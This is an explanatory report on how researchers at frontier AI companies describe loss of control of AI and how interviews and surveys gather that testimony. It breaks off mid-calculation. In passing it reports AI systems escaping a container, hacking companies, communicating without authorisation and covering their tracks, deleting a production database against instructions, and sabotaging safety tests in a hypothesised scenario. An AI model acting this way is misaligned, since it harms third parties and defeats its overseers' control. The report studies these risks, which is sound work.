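# What AI company researchers say about losing control of AI, and how their testimony is gathered

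## What loss of control means and who counts as an insider

Loss of control means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener wrote about this danger decades before anyone could build such systems. Today, some of the people who raise it, and some who dismiss it, work at the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees have given their views in interviews, hearings, open letters, resignation posts and questionnaires.

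Testimony from AI company researchers is hard to use without some agreement on what the words mean. Two engineers may both say "we could lose control", one meaning that a program might ignore an instruction and the other that human government might end.

### Definitions and degrees

A common starting point is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By its definition, loss of control has happened when nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system any longer, and getting control back would be impossible or extremely costly. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps almost the same words. The 2026 report's definition makes clear, as the 2025 wording did not, that a system counts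 even if people could stop it, provided that stopping it would be extremely costly.

Other definitions are looser. In the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that covers ordinary malfunctions. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date".

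Researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to bring some order to this. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, better known as the Loss of Control Playbook, rate events by severity (how many people suffer harm, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They arrive at three degrees:

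- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A coding system wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can end it, though perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the affected systems offline, and recovery is slow.
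- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The example is human extinction.

The boundaries come from a literature review. Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. None fell as low as deviation, so the Playbook reserves the term "loss of control" for the upper two degrees. To place a scenario, its authors converted the estimated economic damage into a score:

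score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Extinction, valued at $550 trillion, scores 100. Bounded loss of control starts at $1.4 billion, which scores about 62. The $1.4 billion is an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security set in 2011 for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

One weakness of the chart is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence and severity, so its two axes rest on a single measurement. They also warn that none of the boundaries is exact. For reading an interview, the dollar boundaries matter less than whether people could still end the situation described and what they would have to give up to do so.

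The degrees of loss of control also explain why two recent sources seem to contradict each other. The Singapore Consensus holds that current AI capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo Research, classes several 2026 incidents with the companies' own AI agents as the first real cases of bounded loss of control. An event that people contained within days can meet the Apollo definition and still fall well short of the Singapore one.

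In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) grade the evidence of loss of control rather than the damage. At level 0 there are no warning signs anywhere. At level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, at level 2 in isolated incidents with systems in real use, and at level 3 in a consistent pattern of such incidents. At level 4 incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work. Testimony is well suited to the lower levels because employees can observe what those levels describe.

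### Extinction, misuse and concentrated power

Interviewees often conflate loss of control with three other fears, most commonly extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Humanity might survive in a marginal role, unable to change course. The Playbook's strict degree fits that case poorly, since all four of its strict scenarios end in extinction. A researcher can, without contradiction, consider permanent loss of control fairly likely and extinction unlikely, and an interviewer who asks only about "catastrophe" will not learn which one the answer refers to.

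Misuse is when a person directs an AI system towards harm and the system obeys. The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, according to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But misuse could cause loss of control if someone built or instructed an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believed people should have less control.

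Concentration of power is nearly the opposite of loss of control, because the AI systems follow instructions and the danger is that very few people give them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, treat it as a separate threat that causes harm by weakening democratic institutions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But the worries they raised most often were concentrated power and rapid progress behind closed doors, so the figure of 20 is not a count of people who expect AI to escape human control.

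The term "loss of control" is also ambiguous about how control is lost. An AI system might actively undermine the measures meant to restrain it, or people might hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. The Singapore Consensus counts both as loss of control, while the International AI Safety Report's chapter on the subject covers only the first. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI gained it. An insider who says "we are already losing control" may mean only that colleagues have stopped reading the code they approve.

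### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

Much of what insiders fear starts with automated AI research at their own companies, meaning AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems. If those systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, the process is called recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents it as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, each better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, so no single program has to rewrite its own code.

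People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) documents. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most tools ever made. Others reserve it for technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and still others care mainly about whether improvement accelerates. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as the AI systems doing the research get better at finding them. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet make a similar argument when they cite diminishing returns as a reason to doubt a runaway process.

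Field and colleagues dealt with the problem by defining each key term for participants when it first came up. They defined automated AI research broadly, as systems that can contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. An earlier definition, which they cite, requires systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. A researcher could truthfully say that systems meeting the broad definition already exist and that those meeting the earlier one are years away.

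Company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues show why the choice of definition matters so much now. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still set the higher-level research directions and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

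A company could lose control of its AI by handing research tasks to a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The agent could skew the training of the next model or sabotage the tests that would expose the misalignment. The next model would inherit the misalignment, be more capable, and help build the model after it, while staff reviewed a shrinking share of the work. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this danger requires only an agent with enough access and too little supervision, not full recursive self-improvement. Their cycle is a reasoned scenario that nobody has observed running from one generation of models to the next.

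### Why outsiders want this testimony

AI companies are the first to use their most capable systems. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Employees can see how unreleased models behave, which safeguards the company applies to them and how managers react when something goes wrong. Outsiders mostly learn these things when a company decides to publish them.

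The size of this advantage is debatable. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that joining a frontier company would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he did not run a proper survey. He thinks the most valuable private knowledge is about how companies train models to behave and what goes wrong when they do, followed by advance knowledge of capabilities. Advance knowledge used to be worth more, since OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, whereas Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally.

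Shlegeris is unusually well connected, so the gap must be wider for a legislator or a journalist. He also expects it to grow if one company pulls far ahead and is under less pressure to release its models. Even so, knowing things a few months early helps an insider only modestly in forecasting the next decade, though it helps a great deal in establishing what happened at the company last week.

### Who counts as an insider

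In this report, an insider is a person who works or has worked at a frontier AI company. Studies define the group differently. Field and colleagues counted five companies as frontier companies, so only 11 of their 25 interviewees were insiders. Seven were current staff and four were former staff, and all 11 were research scientists. The other 14 interviewees came from universities, nonprofits and other firms. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, opened its questionnaire to any employee of those five companies or Microsoft AI, including non-research staff such as recruiters and accountants.

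What insiders can see depends on their job. Safety researchers study how models fail. Capabilities researchers, who try to make models more powerful, are more likely to know what the next model can do. Executives see decisions across the whole company, and they also speak for it. Shlegeris estimates that an ordinary technical employee has closed more than half of the information gap between a well-informed outsider and the chief executive; the rest stays hidden because companies restrict what each team can see. Most of what staff know about rival companies is rumour.

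Former staff may speak more freely, but their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. Some have worked at more than one company. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts the public resignation from Anthropic of Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI.

### Observation, hearsay and forecast

An insider can describe what they saw, say what their colleagues believe, or predict what will happen. A single interview answer often contains all three, and each deserves a different amount of trust.

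"The model disabled its monitor during a test" is an observation. The speaker was there or read the log, and an investigator with access could check it. "Most people on my team are frightened" is a claim about what other people feel. The speaker knows some of them well, but friends tend to resemble each other and colleagues do not confide in everyone. An investigator could test the claim by asking the team. "We will lose control by 2030" is a forecast, and no evidence inside the company can confirm it today. Working there may improve the speaker's judgement of what models will be able to do, but the forecast also depends on governments, competitors and luck. One current company researcher told Field and colleagues that the FBI would raid a company that kept such powerful systems to itself, but a research scientist has no special authority on what the American government will do.

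Interviewers can ask participants to separate their own views from those they have borrowed. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people working on AI safety, asked participants to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. This discourages borrowed opinion but cannot remove it, because colleagues who talk regularly come to share views.

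### Some survey terms

In an interview, the researcher can ask what an answer meant. Many of the studies discussed later use semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares a list of topics but can vary their order and the follow-up questions. Everyone who fills in a questionnaire answers the same fixed questions, so researchers can easily count the answers but have difficulty probing them.

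The response rate is the share of invited people who took part. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, a rate of about 14%. A questionnaire that anyone can open from a shared link has no clear response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw it.

Selection bias is the error that arises when people who take part in a study differ from those who do not. Someone who is very worried about AI may be more willing to spend an hour discussing it than someone who finds the subject silly. A low response rate leaves more room for this error but does not prove that it occurred.

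The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by the number of answers, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose five researchers put the chance of losing control at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The mean is 20% and the median is 5%, mostly because one very worried researcher answered 82%.

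## Research interviews that follow a set protocol

The most detailed study of how AI company researchers think about automated AI research consists of 25 semi-structured interviews, which Severin Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 and published in March 2026. Field conducted them within the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains people in AI safety research and paid for the study. David Krueger, a professor at the AI institute Mila, supervised the work.

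When interviewers follow a set protocol, participants hear much the same questions and definitions, so a difference between two answers probably reflects a difference of opinion. Outsiders can also read the question list and judge how far the interviewer steered people towards an answer.

### Finding participants

Seven of the 25 came from the research literature. Field and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", a runaway version of that process. They wrote to authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had argued for or against such an explosion. Eight more came from 2024 workshops at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, on subjects such as AI that writes code and models that improve themselves without human supervision.

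The other ten came through contacts at MATS and through snowball sampling, in which participants recommend further participants. The interviewer asked for researchers who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with the participant. A personal recommendation can reach a company employee who ignores emails from strangers. But people recommend people they know, and participants in this study said their colleagues mostly thought as they did. Asking for people who might disagree is a sensible way to counter this if participants know any.

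None of these routes recruits typical AI researchers. People who publish on recursive self-improvement or attend a workshop about it already consider the subject worth their time, even if they think the idea is wrong. Field and colleagues do not report which route each of the 11 insiders came through. If most came through MATS, they may worry more about AI than their coworkers do.

### Questions and anonymity

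Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions. The interviewer first asked how AI might speed up AI research and whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion. The interviewer then asked what organisations would do with such systems and how people at work talked about them. The last part covered risks and "red lines", limits whose crossing should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

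Follow-up questions made vague expectations more exact. The interviewer often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind, and 22 of the 25 transcripts contain milestones or evidence of some kind. One current company researcher watched the length of tasks AI can complete unaided, and guessed that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away. A nonprofit researcher would look for AI tools that make AI researchers ten times as productive. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that AI systems have since passed some of the milestones participants named.

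Participants stayed anonymous unless they asked otherwise. Field and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms and employers with descriptions such as "frontier AI company". Participants could skip questions, withdraw or correct their answers within 48 hours, and review their quotations before publication. The interviewer told them at the start that they spoke for themselves, not their employer. The team promised to delete the recordings after transcription and the transcripts at the end of the research.

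These rules make it less risky for an employee to be candid, but readers can't tell whether two company participants share an employer, or whether either works on safety. Once the transcripts are gone, nobody can check how the team interpreted them. The protection was also incomplete, since the appendix prints one PhD student's university beside the student's quotations.

### From transcripts to counts

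To count opinions in free conversation, a researcher has to decide which remarks express the same opinion. The first author used inductive coding, which means reading the transcripts first and building themes from whatever recurs in them. Coders who start from a fixed list of themes can miss a worry that nobody anticipated. But inductive themes depend heavily on one reader's judgement. If a participant says that regulators will never keep up, one coder might file the remark under politics and another under losing control of AI.

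The usual check is for two people to code the same transcripts separately and compare the results. Raw agreement flatters them, because two coders who both use a theme often will agree often by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find a theme in 18 of 25 transcripts and agree on 21 of the 25. Their observed agreement is 84%. They would agree on about 60% by chance, so kappa is about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

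Field and colleagues have no such figure because, as they acknowledge, the first author coded alone. For four charts, they used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the participants by position. They gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and instructed it to choose a category, extract supporting quotations and label the position as explicit or implied. Claude could also classify a participant as having taken no clear position.

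Processing each transcript separately keeps one participant's answers from affecting how another's are classified. But the paper describes no human recheck, and one of the companies whose staff took part makes Claude. One of the four charts shows how high participants ranked the risk from automated AI research, so the headline count of 20 out of 25 may depend on Claude's classifications.

Some of the paper's totals do not match. The abstract lists concentrated power among the most frequent concerns, but the results report it in only six transcripts. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models for internal use. In the results, 20 participants took a clear position: ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend. These mismatches do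 not invalidate the study, but its totals are best treated as approximate.

### What participants feared

The results give the number of transcripts, out of 25, in which each concern appeared:

| Concern | What participants meant | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified risk | Automated AI research makes the other dangers of AI worse | 18 |
| Adaptation lag | AI development outpaces people's ability to understand or control it | 17 |
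| Concentrated power | The first organisation to automate AI research gains a lead nobody can close | 6 |
| Lost relevance | People, including AI researchers, are no longer needed | 6 |
| Commercial pressure | Competition pushes companies to use the systems quickly | 3 |

Interviewees worried more about speed than about any particular disaster. A nonprofit researcher told Field and colleagues, "It just speeds up other threat models." On this view, a danger that people might have had ten years to prepare for arrives in two or three.

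Sixteen interviewees also expressed doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 of them must be among the 20 who ranked automated AI research as a grave risk. These opinions are compatible, because even doubling the speed of AI research would halve the time for writing laws or testing safeguards. According to Field, the interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process.

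The doubts were mostly technical. Participants named a shortage of computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and a shortage of good data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out experiments and thinking of ones worth running, and often expected thinking of them to be harder for AI. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are hugely valuable, but that experts with decades of experience struggle to pick those few in advance, so developers have little to train a model on.

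Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Field and colleagues mention a larger group, mostly academics, who accepted the possibility but worried little about it. With 20 people counted as worried and two as dismissive, that group can hardly have had more than three members.

Participants who expected companies to keep research models internal gave commercial reasons. In 12 transcripts they said that releasing a model would help competitors, and in ten that computing power used to serve customers is lost to research. The main counterargument, also in ten transcripts, was that companies need revenue and investors. A startup founder thought that researchers absorbed in superintelligence forget that their employers must raise billions of dollars every year.

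Participants who expected internal use were also more likely to worry about oversight. All of them spoke before July 2026, when, as Field recounts, an internal OpenAI model broke out of its container and compromised a third party.

### Loss of control in the questions and answers

None of the 14 questions mentions loss of control. The interviewer asked whether participants saw any risks from AI systems that do AI research, and how worried they were about these compared with other AI risks. Participants who spoke of losing control raised the subject themselves, which makes their answers better evidence than a yes to a leading question.

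By then, though, participants had heard an intelligence explosion defined as a process that, past a certain point, sustains itself and no longer requires human intervention. The interviewer also asked whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and gave those who had not a summary in which AI improves itself faster than humans can follow. Participants who went on to worry about people falling behind were partly repeating an idea the interviewer had given them.

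The 17 transcripts under "adaptation lag" come closest to a count of people who fear losing control of AI, but the theme is too broad to measure that fear. It covers slow regulators and baffled scientists as well as AI systems that nobody can restrain, so it could include participants who only expect legislators to act too late.

The interviews describe how people might lose control of AI by handing decisions over to it. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck in AI research and companies to try hard to remove them. Field reports that the pessimists in general reasoned the same way, saying that companies would have a reason to drop human oversight once research went better without it. The optimists replied that people could still set the goals and enjoy the results, such as faster science and better medicine. Field does not say how many participants held each view.

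One current company researcher described the loss of understanding in three steps. First, people can no longer explain how a model works at all. Then the model stops reasoning in steps that people can read. Finally, it achieves things that people could not follow even if it tried its best to explain. The same researcher expected gradual change that people could observe, and rejected the idea that self-improvement would begin suddenly.

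Participants disagreed about whether red lines would help. One company researcher called verifying compliance "a nightmare". Another thought that AI might cross a near-term threshold without much consequence, and that any limit set now would look silly later. A forecasting researcher thought that the more exactly a rule defines a threshold, the less that threshold has to do with the danger that prompted the rule.

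Transparency had far more support. Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured measures based on it. In the later essay, Field writes that the interviewees agreed "universally" that government and the public need to see more of what companies develop. That may be fair to most of them, but the paper does not support the word "universally".

### Company researchers and academics

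The sharpest disagreement was between company researchers and academics. Current company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. The four former company researchers had mixed views. Field reports that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected present trends to continue until AI can match human AI researchers.

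All the company researchers said people at work regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, and several said their leaders encouraged it. By contrast, one student said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being a bit of a crackpot" in other people's eyes, and a professor called scepticism part of academic culture. One company researcher believed academics avoid the topic for fear of losing funding.

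Participants offered three explanations for the divide. One was that people who believe in the technology leave universities to join the companies. Another was that company researchers have watched their own models exceed predictions, which makes further surprises easier to believe. A former company researcher recalled that critics' arguments from two and four years earlier had "just turned out to be false". Sceptics attributed the divide to hype, because companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what they can do.

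If insiders believe in rapid progress because they have seen it, their opinion reflects information that academics lack. Their agreement with one another means much less if they joined because they already believed in it. Hype explains public statements better than it explains these interviews, because anonymous quotations don't help a company raise money. Employees may still come to believe their own company's pitch, though.

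The team cannot separate these explanations because it interviewed each person only once. Interviewing researchers before they join a company and again two years later would help. The academics' accounts of their own culture raise another problem, because if PhD students keep quiet about self-improving AI to avoid ridicule, universities will look more sceptical than they are.

Some interviewees did not fit the divide between company researchers and academics. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while the company researcher who expected gradual change sounded closer to the academics. Field and colleagues heard of similar scepticism in China and parts of Europe, but they call this evidence speculative because it came from so few people.

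### Earlier interview studies

Earlier researchers chose their interviewees differently. For *Interviews*, Vael Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 about how they saw advanced AI and its risks. Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to two AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five by recommendation. Random selection gave people with no interest in AI safety a fair chance of being invited, but they could still decline, and by Gates's rough estimate fewer than 5% of those invited responded. About two thirds of the 97 worked only in academia, so the results are better evidence of views in the field than of views inside AI companies.

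Gates presented participants with arguments for concern and asked what they thought. One was that highly intelligent systems would not pursue exactly what their designers intended. Another was that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, so asking about it comes close to asking about loss of control directly. Participants were divided on both arguments. Those who rejected the second mostly said that developers would not give AI goals that lead to such behaviour, or that people or other AI systems would oversee the AI. Seventeen participants said they worried more about misuse.

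The Gates data also show how much a coding rule can change a result. Of the 95 people who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. The analysis counted anyone who ever agreed as agreeing, which gives 55 supporters. Counting anyone who ever disagreed as disagreeing would leave at most 37.

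In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% of participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. An interviewer who argues a case will partly create the opinions that the study then records. However, 83 of the participants let Gates publish their anonymised transcripts, so readers who doubt the findings can code the interviews again. They can't do this with Field's study because of its deletion rule.

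The participants gave their answers before the release of ChatGPT, so their opinions are dated. Three quarters of them thought humanity would eventually build AI able to do the work of a chief executive or a scientist, but only 32% of that group expected it within 50 years.

Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer working with FAR AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spoke to 17 people for *Big Picture AI Safety*. All of them already gave some credence to the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Three worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The participants answered under their own names, so readers can consider each insider's job when weighing their answers.

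The interviewer asked directly whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how it would most likely happen and how probable it was. Seven participants accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, argued that the story depends on AI misreading its instructions, whereas current models usually grasp what a user wants from a few words. He could imagine AI taking over only if a person told it to. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered deception the main danger to test for, and thought that developers could rule it out only by learning to read the inner workings of neural networks.

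Two company researchers could disagree about where the danger comes from, even among people chosen for taking it seriously. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the remaining eight participants should not be counted as undecided, and "seven accepted the takeover story" means that at least seven did.

Readers of *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about its choice of interviewees. One complained that it favoured staff of AI companies and associates of a large funder, Open Philanthropy, whom this reader considered more optimistic than safety researchers elsewhere. Another replied that nobody could say what a representative sample would be, since one might weight everyone in the field equally or by influence. The interviewer had also approached the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older and historically influential safety organisation that several participants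 criticised, but nobody there was available.

Krueger, who later supervised Field's study, was one of the 17. He found it highly plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to having superhuman AI "running amok" in under a month. The two studies draw on overlapping groups of people, so they are not fully independent evidence, though his part in both does not discredit either.

Two smaller projects from 2024 examined how far AI could automate AI research. In one, David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily tasks, what AI might take over and how to test for it. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work, according to its *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) reports that two of the eight expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language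 descriptions within five years. Their accounts of their working hours suggested that this could automate at least half of their jobs. Two others expected only modest gains, and one of them called a productivity improvement of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four fell in between.

Asking about tasks made the disagreement testable. All eight interviewees predicted that over five years automation would concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Two years later, Anthropic reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools but cautions, according to Field, that this probably does not mean they are eight times as productive. So far the optimists look closer on the volume of code, but it is still hard to tell from a count of lines whether the gain in research exceeds the pessimist's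 50%.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked each participant to assume that a company replaces every employee with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much intellectual labour. The participants estimated that AI progress would run between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. Most thought the company would spend its time waiting for experiments to finish, because the scenario did not include a matching increase in computing power for experiments.

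Giving all five participants the same scenario makes their answers easy to compare, but it gives them no chance to say that the scenario will never happen. The Forethought team found all five through its own professional contacts, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The answers in this study and Owen's bear on how quickly recursive self-improvement might proceed, but neither study was designed to find out whether people would stay in control.

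### Reasons and shares

Twenty of the 25 participants saw automated AI research as one of the gravest risks, but this doesn't show that four in five AI researchers do. Even if Field and colleagues had drawn their participants at random from all AI researchers and everyone had accepted, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 91%. Instead, they chose people who work on the subject or had a connection to the team, and most of those invited did not take part. The 11 insiders are an even smaller sample, from a workforce of many thousands.

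Interviews are much better at showing that an opinion exists inside the companies, and why people hold it, than how common it is. If one current company researcher says that fixed red lines would be a mistake, that is enough to show that not all insiders want them. Readers can also evaluate the researcher's reasons, whatever the sample size. People who did not take part may hold other opinions, so the full range may be wider than a study finds.

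Questionnaires, such as the one Field ran separately in 2025, are the right tool for counting how many employees hold each opinion. Interviews can improve questionnaires by showing which words people understand differently. For instance, a question about "adaptation lag" would need to be split into at least two, one about slow institutions and one about AI that people can no longer restrain.

Repeating the interviews would also show whether insiders are changing their minds. Field recommends that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, run a standing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Officials could then learn what these researchers observe and expect, independently of what their employers announce.

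## Confidential interviews by consultants and journalists

The US government has already paid for interviews similar to the anonymous ones that Field recommends. In late 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs officials on AI, to assess the dangers of advanced AI and propose a response. The firm spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and published its action plan in March 2024. According to DailyAI, the work cost $250,000.

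Consultants and journalists hear things that employees would not say under their own names. But they choose whom to quote and rarely publish their questions or transcripts, so readers have to trust them much more than a researcher with a published protocol.

### Who spoke to Gladstone

The figure of 200 includes people outside the AI companies. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes conversations with American, British and Canadian officials, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the AI companies. Its executive summary does not break the total down.

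In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris, the firm's chief executive, explained how the firm chose its interviewees. The founders already knew many of the field's main contributors. They set out to hear from company leaders, people who doubt the risks and researchers who worry about them, and they spoke to executive, policy, safety and capabilities teams. This is a reasonable way to find the range of opinion inside the companies.

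Worried employees had more reason to talk than researchers who thought their company was doing fine. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, quotes Harris as saying that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe.

Harris told GZERO Media that the founders had expected AI to accelerate radically ever since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and that they were briefing cabinet secretaries before they won the contract. Their prior views may have helped them ask good questions, but may also have influenced the answers. Readers can't judge this from the executive summary because it doesn't list the questions.

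Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, reports that a State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the plan, but stressed that it does not represent the government's views.

### What the unnamed staff said

Perrigo's article contains the most specific complaints. One employee worried that their company cut corners because it did not want to slow down. Gladstone's consultants summarised this as a "lax approach to safety", which may be stronger or weaker than what the employee said. Another employee thought their company had too few measures to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, even though the company expected to build it soon.

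Many technical staff privately judged that their companies could not stop a skilled attacker from stealing their models. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices believed the company was gaming its safety evaluations. A developer can do this by training a model to pass tests whose questions are known in advance. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Perrigo's request for comment.

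Gladstone named neither the employees nor their companies, so readers could not tell whether the complaints concerned one company or four. Nor could they check the claims about containment, security and evaluations, though an inspector with access could have. The worry about containment looked more reasonable after an OpenAI model broke out of its container in July 2026, but the incident does not prove the employee right, because nobody outside Gladstone knows which company the employee meant.

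Egan's and Perrigo's articles both rest on Gladstone's interviews, so they are not independent reports of alarm inside the companies. Some of the alarm was already public. Egan writes of "private concerns" at the companies about losing control of their systems, but the matching sentence in the executive summary cites two published documents, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of a team to work on controlling very capable AI and Anthropic's policy on when to halt or restrict its models. Gladstone may have heard the same worry in private, but a reader of the news coverage could easily mistake what the companies had published for a leak.

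Harris told Perrigo that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most worried. Testing this would require counting well-informed employees who are calm as well as those who are alarmed. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried are more likely to follow the risks.

In a companion document, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) report concerns among researchers at the leading companies about systems developed over the following 12 to 36 months, a period that ends in November 2026. The researchers thought these systems might be able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks, help design biological weapons and direct swarms of autonomous agents.

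The part about agents has proved fairly accurate. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into companies during the summer of 2026, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. The hacks were far from catastrophic, but a claim about what AI "may be capable of" is hard to refute, because a model can have a dangerous ability that nobody uses.

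In the same document, Harris and colleagues relay a concern that company lawyers stop researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in their papers, but they do not say how many people raised it. If the practice was common, published research understated what staff believed, which would be a good reason to interview them confidentially.

### A private poll about 2024

According to Egan, Gladstone also privately asked AI experts at the leading companies how likely they thought it was that an AI incident during 2024 could have "global and irreversible effects". The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone cautioned that the estimates were informal and likely subject to significant bias.

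Neither Egan's article nor the executive summary gives the number of people asked or the exact question, which makes the range hard to use. If Gladstone asked 20 people, for example, a range of 4% to 20% could mean that 19 answered 4% and one answered 20%, for a mean of 4.8%. It could also mean that 19 answered 20% and one answered 4%, for a mean of 19.2%.

The phrase "global and irreversible effects" is also loose. It would include human extinction, but it might also include misuse, or the theft of a powerful model that nobody could recall. Gladstone defines loss of control much more narrowly, as a future AI system becoming so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Nobody can tell how much of a 20% estimate referred to loss of control in this sense.

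### Scoring the forecast

No such incident occurred in 2024, but that is only weak evidence that the experts who said 20% were wrong.

A person who puts the chance of an event at 20% also puts the chance of no event at 80%. Compare this person with someone who had said 1%, and so gave 99% to a quiet year. The usual way to weigh the two forecasts is to divide the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

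0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81

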